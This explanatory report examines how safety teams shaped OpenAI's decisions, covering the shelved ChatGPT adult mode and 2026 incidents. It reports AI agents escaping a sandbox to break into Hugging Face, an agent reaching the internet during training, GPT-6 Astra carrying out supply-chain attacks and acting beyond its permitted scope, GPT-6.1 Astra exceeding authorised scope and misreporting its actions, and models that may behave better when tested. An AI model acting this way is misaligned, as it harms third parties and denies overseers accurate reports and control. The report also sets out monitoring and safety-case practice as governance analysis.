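OpenAI could also have made adult mode depend less on the age-prediction model. Altman had promised erotica to "verified" adults, which suggests that people would have to prove their age, but according to The Next Web the company relied on prediction instead of strict identity checks. If, for example, one minor in ten tried to use adult mode and a selfie check wrongly accepted 5% of them, 0.5% of minors would get in.

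- With the age model alone, 10% of the 12 million misclassified minors get in, or 1.2 million.
- With a selfie check for everyone and no age model, 10 million minors try and 500,000 get in.
- With both, 1.2 million reach the check and 60,000 get in. The real number would probably be higher, because a 17-year-old who seems adult to the model may also look adult in a photograph.

The product team could therefore have partly made up for the lack of an accurate age model by asking every adult who wanted the feature for a selfie, though this drives away customers and raises privacy concerns. It is not clear whether OpenAI considered doing so.

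### Why OpenAI postponed it

The age-prediction model probably explains the first delay. OpenAI didn't begin rolling it out until 20 January, so a feature that relied on it could hardly have launched in December.

The age-prediction model's errors are less convincing as the main reason for the indefinite hold in March. OpenAI said then that it wanted to study how erotic chats affect people, which even a perfect age model could not show. In August it trusted the same model enough to use it for ChatGPT for Teens, a version of the chatbot with tighter restrictions, yet adult mode stayed on hold. But a teenager mistaken for an adult would get only the ordinary chatbot in the first case, and explicit conversations in the second. OpenAI may reasonably have judged the model good enough only for ChatGPT for Teens.

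Another technical problem was that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and reversing this was harder than its engineers expected. Models trained on data that included sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out. Staff also struggled to block scenes involving children or a lack of consent while allowing other erotica.

OpenAI's explanation in early March was that other work came first. This fits the timing, because the company closed its video app Sora in the same week it shelved adult mode. TechSpot describes both decisions as part of a move towards business products and away from "side quests". Competing priorities would explain why engineers stopped working on the feature, but not why they would need a research programme before resuming.

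OpenAI's advisers and employees had raised objections months earlier. When the company briefed its well-being council in January, all eight members opposed adult mode, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming close bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it meant to go ahead. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's role as advising the company and asking it questions, and in January the council's advice did not change the plan. Employees also worried about compulsive use, requests for increasingly extreme material, and people withdrawing from real relationships.

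OpenAI's legal risk was also rising. By March, it faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025. The week it shelved adult mode, OpenAI listed these cases among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, was also looking into chatbots and young people's mental health. On the day of the Financial Times's report, a verdict held Instagram and YouTube responsible for a teenager's severe depression, according to Lui's *Open AI enterre son projet de conversations érotiques avec l'IA*, but the ruling came too late to have caused OpenAI's decision. In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others.

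Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, which summarises the Financial Times's account, gives investor criticism and internal resistance as the decisive reasons for shelving the product.

NDTV reports that the Wall Street Journal's sources blamed the March delay on competing products, caution and technical problems. That explanation is probably right. Legal risk and limited expected profit seem to best explain why OpenAI stopped promising the feature, since both gave it a reason to stop working on the technical problems. The planned research on emotional attachment closely matches the council's January warning. Leaders may have accepted that advice, or they may have used it as a respectable reason for a commercial decision.

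### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, had warned colleagues about weak safeguards against child exploitation and about other harms from adult mode, according to Gadget Review's *OpenAI’s X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt*. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence.

The Wall Street Journal first reported Beiermeister's firing. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, OpenAI told her it was for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She told the Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false". OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to her safety concerns.

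Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, calls Beiermeister's dismissal "shady", and Gadget Review suggests that the company was getting rid of a critic. Neither offers evidence beyond the timing. The dismissal came a few weeks before the council's unanimous objection, while OpenAI still planned to launch within three months, so the suspicion is understandable. But the complaint against Beiermeister could be unrelated to opposing the project, and nobody outside the company has seen the evidence for it. Beiermeister is now a partner at the venture capital firm Founders Fund.

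Whatever the reason for Beiermeister's dismissal, the case suggests that a policy team's power can be limited. Rules about what a chatbot may say are normally such a team's main tool, but Altman announced a major change to them on social media without telling staff first. Beiermeister could argue against the change inside the company, but there is no sign that she could have blocked it.

### "Not ready" and "should not ship"

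Some objections to adult mode were that it was not ready and could launch once a particular problem was solved, while others were that the feature itself was a mistake and should not ship. A better age-prediction model would have answered few of them.

| Objection | Would a perfect age model answer it? |
|---|---|
| Minors would get access | Mostly, though some would borrow an adult's account |
| Adults could become emotionally dependent | No |
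| Use could become compulsive or displace real relationships | No, except among minors |
| The model produces illegal scenes | No, that needs a different filter |
| The profit is too small for the risk | Partly, since fewer scandals would involve children |

If the model's owners had cut the share of minors classed as adults from 12% to 1%, the first objection would have been much weaker. The council's worry about adults would have been just as serious, because it concerned people the model had classed correctly.

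OpenAI did not name the team behind the age model when it announced the rollout. Whoever owned the model could measure its errors, recommend a cut-off and say that it needed more work. That was enough to delay a feature that relied on the model, but not to cancel it. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a maximum acceptable error rate, so senior managers could have accepted a rate of 12% or rejected one of 1%.

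Altman's promise also gave the model's owners a deadline. About two months before the planned launch, he cited the company's new tools as a reason to relax the rules for adults, while OpenAI was still developing age prediction to protect teenagers. In its January post, OpenAI said that age prediction helped it "treat adults like adults". Each time OpenAI missed a launch date, the model's owners were expected to fix its accuracy, even if some of them thought adult mode was a bad idea.

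Somebody in that position may be tempted to keep saying "not ready" because managers take an error rate more seriously than a moral objection. This works until the error rate improves. Then they have to drop the objection or admit they had a different one all along, which makes their future warnings less believable.

The delay in the age-prediction model may have helped the people who opposed adult mode altogether. If the model had been accurate in December, OpenAI could have launched adult mode before it briefed the council in January and before investors' doubts became public. Withdrawing a feature people were already using would have been harder than shelving one nobody had tried. The delay gave critics about three months, but other people's arguments and the company's legal and financial worries then led OpenAI to shelve the feature.

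The research OpenAI promised in March should address the objection that an age model cannot resolve. OpenAI gave no date for finishing it and does not seem to have said publicly what result would rule out adult mode. Without a stated criterion, managers could treat a lower error rate in the age model as sufficient reason to launch.

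## OpenAI in 2026: safety approval for research runs and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

The earlier cases concern what a company sells. In 2026, OpenAI also began to require safety approval for research that no customer would see.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills escaped their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) that the company was not monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do.

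According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, and checked each kind of job before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold.

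On 7 August, OpenAI had also become concerned about Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the break-in. After staff tested it, the company could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for Critical models even during development, so it already gave the company a reason to restrict research on Astra. OpenAI now said it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework.

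### Approval at three points

The new requirements apply when a training run starts or continues, when an alarm goes off during the run, and when a model moves to a wider group of users.

The requirement for training runs is a safety case, a type of document that safety-critical industries have long used to justify deploying a system (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). OpenAI applied the idea to training, before deployment. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it wrote that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documents. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework that would turn its guidelines into rules.

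Six weeks later, the practice seems to have become compulsory. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI said in November that every research job involving AI agents must have an approved safety case.

The September guidelines cover training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of them. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating at its tasks, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. They should also track whether a model can tell that it is being tested, because it may then behave better than usual.

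OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research in sandboxes, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage.

During a research run, OpenAI's monitoring software tracks what models do and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

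The time limit reverses the usual burden of proof. At the engagement-driven company in the interview studies, a harmful feature stayed because nobody had strong enough evidence against it. Under OpenAI's rule, doubt is enough to pause a run, and the people on call don't need to persuade a vice-president first.

OpenAI does not explain whether the safety team can pause a run if the research team, one of the three teams that receive the page, objects. The frequency of alerts also matters. If the software sent 20 top-priority alerts a week, 19 of them false, and staff could clear nine in ten of the false ones in time, they would pause about two harmless runs a week.

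Researchers would then press for a less sensitive alarm. If a higher threshold cut the alerts to five a week, four of them false, staff would pause a harmless run only about once every two and a half weeks, but the alarm might miss the next real escape. Whoever sets the threshold may therefore have more influence over research than the staff who respond to the alerts.

### What the monitoring costs

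OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. At 20%, jobs that run models on 10,000 chips would need roughly another 2,000 for monitoring.

The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. From 7 August it also covered every other use of Astra with tools. By October it had been extended to employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

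A spokesperson said customers would not be charged for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. If the share were 30%, a 20% overhead would add 6% to the company's total and leave researchers fewer chips for experiments. The safety team then has to defend that use of compute at every budget review. The monitors may come to need less compute, as Anthropic's classifiers did.

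The new security rules also caused what OpenAI called "great cost and delays" to its research, because staff had to move each kind of job to a more secure environment before it could resume. Staff moved safety and alignment research first, so the safety teams could resume work before colleagues building more capable models.

OpenAI accepted these drawbacks without knowing whether its rivals applied similar standards. In a later proposal, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for common standards, so that companies taking more precautions don't fall behind. Each company would have to prove it had enough safeguards before its models passed a set capability level, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. With a common standard, a product team could no longer argue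 that a competitor was shipping without the same checks.

Outsiders disagreed about how much the August pause meant. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign, but thought a slowdown should last until a laboratory meets a safety standard rather than for a fixed time. Andrew Freedman, of the AI safety group Fathom, thought the effort looked genuine, but that whether it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned. Anthropic argued at the time that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue.

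### The alarm on 20 September

A real incident tested the new system five weeks later. During a training run on 20 September, an agent exploited a fault in the part of the network that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline.

The monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The alert was genuine and couldn't have been shown to be false, so if it was top-priority, the rule required a pause about two hours earlier.

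OpenAI may have had good reasons for the delay. The alert might have had a lower priority, or staff might have let the run continue while they traced what the agent had done. But a rule that relies on people to pause a run is weaker than an automatic pause, which OpenAI recommended in guidelines published eight days later.

The claims and evidence below are invented examples of what a safety case for such a run might have contained, for comparison with the incident.

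| Claim | Evidence that staff might offer | What happened on 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach the internet | Test models tried to escape and failed | It reached a public chatbot |
| Staff will soon know if it does | The monitors catch a replay of the July break-in | The alert came within 15 minutes |
| Staff will stop the run quickly | Practice drills | They took about two and a half hours |

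OpenAI did carry out a replay like the one in the second row, running its new monitors on the recorded activity from July. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded the monitoring in response to that incident, so the replay was probably an easier test than a new kind of escape would be.

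After the September incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In November it announced Control Room, a central service that must authorise every research job and lets staff stop jobs quickly.

### Who holds the power

OpenAI has said much more about the checks than about who decides whether a model or run has passed them. The table shows who makes each decision, as far as OpenAI's public statements make this clear.

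| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Approving a safety case for a research run | Apparently not public |
| Pausing a run after a top-priority alert | The safety, security and research staff who receive the page |
| Halting training across the company | OpenAI names no person or committee |
| Moving a model into internal use | Unnamed reviewers, who may involve the Safety Advisory Group |
| Releasing a model with dangerous capabilities | Company leaders, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group |

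The clearest new power belongs to the people on call, who can briefly pause a single run without the chief executive's permission. Somebody else decides when the run resumes, but OpenAI does not seem to have said who.

Who approves a safety case matters a great deal because the people who write one usually want the work to go ahead. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* includes a contributor's warning that asking people to argue that something is safe may encourage them to look for reasons to believe it. If researchers both wrote and approved their own cases, the documents would record their confidence but do little to test it. If a separate safety team approved them, that team would have the authority to stop research, which none of the safety teams in the earlier cases had.

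Joshua Clymer, who has worked on safety cases, defends them in the same discussion, arguing that writing one makes researchers think more clearly. Doing so helped him notice that a fault can be too rare to appear in tests but still appear in use. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, a team that runs 10,000 tests has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Once the model handles ten million tasks a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. A reviewer who understands this can ask for more tests or better monitoring, but only a reviewer who can reject the case can require them.

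The Safety Advisory Group advises OpenAI's leaders on launches, but its role in research is less certain. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote only that its judgements at each stage "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee.

This is practical, since a small group can hardly read a safety case for every research job. But it probably means that the staff who handle routine cases choose which ones the group sees. A case that only looks routine, like the July test that OpenAI had not thought worth monitoring, may never reach the group.

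Outsiders have little power to check any of this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, applies to models it has released and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally. Safety approval for research runs is therefore mostly a rule that OpenAI set for itself and can change.

On 16 November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine parts of its safety work. One of them, Transluce, will see some of the documents behind the safety cases and is due to learn in early 2027 how test results affect release decisions, which might answer some of the questions above. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He also notes that Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that these assessors will get much less.

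Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the agreements, arguing that the terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals was that the researchers had improperly shared information with outside collaborators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had asked colleagues why the company was still negotiating over access that Altman had already promised. The dismissals may have been justified, but they could make other staff more careful about what they tell the assessors.

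### The model that stayed on the shelf

OpenAI had released Astra as GPT-6 Astra by early September and planned to add an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to ChatGPT and Codex in October. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day, according to Ray's (2026) *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

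Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the reason was that the new version did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether the model stayed within the scope a user had authorised, and the other measured whether it reported its own actions accurately.

Suppose a programmer asks the model to fix a bug in one file. The model decides that the real problem is in a shared database, changes the database without asking, and then reports that it changed only the file. The two failures are much worse together than either would be alone, because the false report keeps the programmer from discovering the unauthorized change.

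GPT-6.1 Astra had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was difficult to make a model that pushes through obstacles and still stays within its limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. If a model lacks permission to open a folder and finds another way in, a test of task completion counts that as a success, and only a test of scope counts it as a failure. The thumbs-up data behind the 2025 flattery update had the same weakness, but this time OpenAI also had tests for the fault and acted on the results.

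After that update, OpenAI had promised to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. GPT-6.1 Astra seems to be the first publicly known case in which it blocked one for those reasons. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had both reassured themselves that a new model was not much more dangerous than ones people could already use, but in 2026 a comparison with the previous model counted against the new one.

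#### Other reasons to shelve it

The tests may not have been the only reason for the cancellation. Recent incidents had given OpenAI strong cause to avoid releasing a model that exceeded its instructions. These included the break-in at Hugging Face, the escape on 20 September and, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), an experimental model's access to an Australian health system database. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had interacted inappropriately with American government websites. A similar incident involving a customer's agent would have been very damaging, particularly because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

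The UK's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated computer networks, without OpenAI's standard safeguards. The model carried out a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and went ahead anyway. The institute noted that the model might have behaved differently if it suspected it was in a simulation. Still, OpenAI would have had trouble explaining why it was releasing a successor that was worse at staying within scope.

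Waiting also cost OpenAI relatively little, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. The earlier cases suggest that a safety team loses influence when a product team has a substitute for the safety team's tool. A substitute for the model seems to increase the safety team's influence, because the company loses only the improvement when it postpones a launch. Without a recent model on sale, OpenAI would have had to weigh Jain's two evaluations against much more revenue.

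The halt in training may also have contributed. Fixing the model probably required more training, and OpenAI had stopped training its strongest models for 11 days shortly before October, the planned launch month. If that halt included GPT-6.1 Astra, the company would have had trouble launching it on time.

Finally, the faults would have made GPT-6.1 Astra a worse product, because customers who hand long tasks to an agent need to know what it did. The product team therefore had some reason of its own to agree. It lacked that reason with adult mode, where the objections mostly concerned harm that paying users might not notice or complain about.

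The test results were probably the direct cause of the cancellation. Jain named specific faults, and OpenAI announced the decision the day before its developer conference, when a company would normally want a new model to show. In mid-November, long after the 11-day halt had ended, OpenAI was still giving GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back to meet its safety standards. The other pressures made it much easier to act on the results. It is less clear whether the same two scores would have stopped a launch in a quiet month, with no earlier version to sell.

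OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the scores or the standard the model missed, and no public account names the person who made the decision. Jain's public role is still a change, because chief executives announced the earlier delays: Altman for the open-weight model in 2025 and Amodei for Anthropic's training in 2026. This time the head of a safety organisation explained the decision. Jain's staff may have had real authority, or OpenAI's leaders may have made the decision and wanted a safety specialist to explain it.

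### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which had run the company's tests for catastrophic risks, at the end of July, weeks after the break-in. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

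*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article based on the Financial Times report, carries a correction with OpenAI's denial, in which The Next Web admits it should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. The newspaper and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether a group organised like this is still a team.

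Constantin argues that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. Suppose OpenAI would postpone a release if the chance of a severe problem exceeded 10%, and the specialists in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement each estimate a 5% chance in their own area. Each could reasonably recommend going ahead. But if the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one severe problem is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Someone has to be responsible for calculating that combined risk.

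Spreading a tool's owners across teams also makes it harder for them to act together. A single team that runs all the tests can tell managers it needs another week. Specialists in separate teams each control only part of the testing, and each works daily with colleagues who may be waiting for the release. In Emerson's account, people gain power by forming a coalition, so splitting up a group should reduce its members' power. A product manager may also find one specialist easier to replace than a whole team.

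On the other hand, specialists who work inside other teams may learn of a problem earlier, as the ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study did when teams consulted them at the idea stage. Jain could also combine the specialists' findings, if they all really report to one head of safety who sits in on release decisions. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Jain explained two months after the reported change, suggests that OpenAI's safety organisation still had some influence. But it is weak evidence about the old Preparedness work, because it concerned scope and honesty rather than biological weapons. The Next Web reports that several senior safety staff had left the company, including its head of ethics.

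### What a cancelled launch leaves out

Some researchers think that delaying a public launch does little good if the company continues to use the model. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives three reasons: thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and the model itself may pursue unintended goals while the company uses it. METR still supported tests before release, but it wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before many employees began using a model.

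The mid-2026 blog post *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and argues that such delays can do harm. It says the greatest danger comes when a company uses one AI system to build the next. If the first has bad goals, it may pass them to a more capable successor before anyone considers releasing that successor, so a safety check at public launch may come too late.

A delay also widens the gap between what insiders and everyone else can use. If a company finishes a better model every two months and releases each one at once, the public always has the newest model. If it holds each model back for four months but keeps developing, its staff will use a model two generations ahead of the one outsiders can study. Journalists, governments and independent researchers will then be slower to notice what AI can do, and a few people will have the most powerful systems to themselves. The post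 gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had used internally from 24 February while holding back its public release.

The post's writer tentatively recommends against delaying public launches unless the company also slows development and internal use, but accepts several objections. Holding a model back can reduce the near-term risk that criminals will use it to make weapons or attack computers. Public release also helps competitors build their own models faster, which the writer considers perhaps its biggest drawback. And a company that has learned to delay launches may find it easier to delay internal use later.

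OpenAI replies that its reviews now come earlier. It requires a safety review before employees can use a model, and for Astra it introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation before wider internal use. It also paused training in August and September, and Anthropic later postponed the start of its next model's training. These measures cover the stage of concern in the blog post, which a review at launch would miss.

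OpenAI's experience supports testing models before internal use, but also shows the limits of such testing. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that OpenAI gave to a limited number of employees. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Nobody had seen these failures before, so the safety team could not have written the new tests in advance, and some internal use was necessary to learn about them.

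Employees can connect a model to OpenAI's code, Slack messages and internal systems, so a model that exceeds its instructions could do more damage inside the company than when most customers use it. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants development to be safe both internally and when it ships to users, but that it holds the models it releases to a particularly high standard. The standard for internal use may therefore be lower.

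GPT-6.1 Astra would show how much this matters. OpenAI said it would investigate why the model had got worse and keep refining it, possibly for later versions of GPT-6. It does not seem to have said whether its employees are still using the model.
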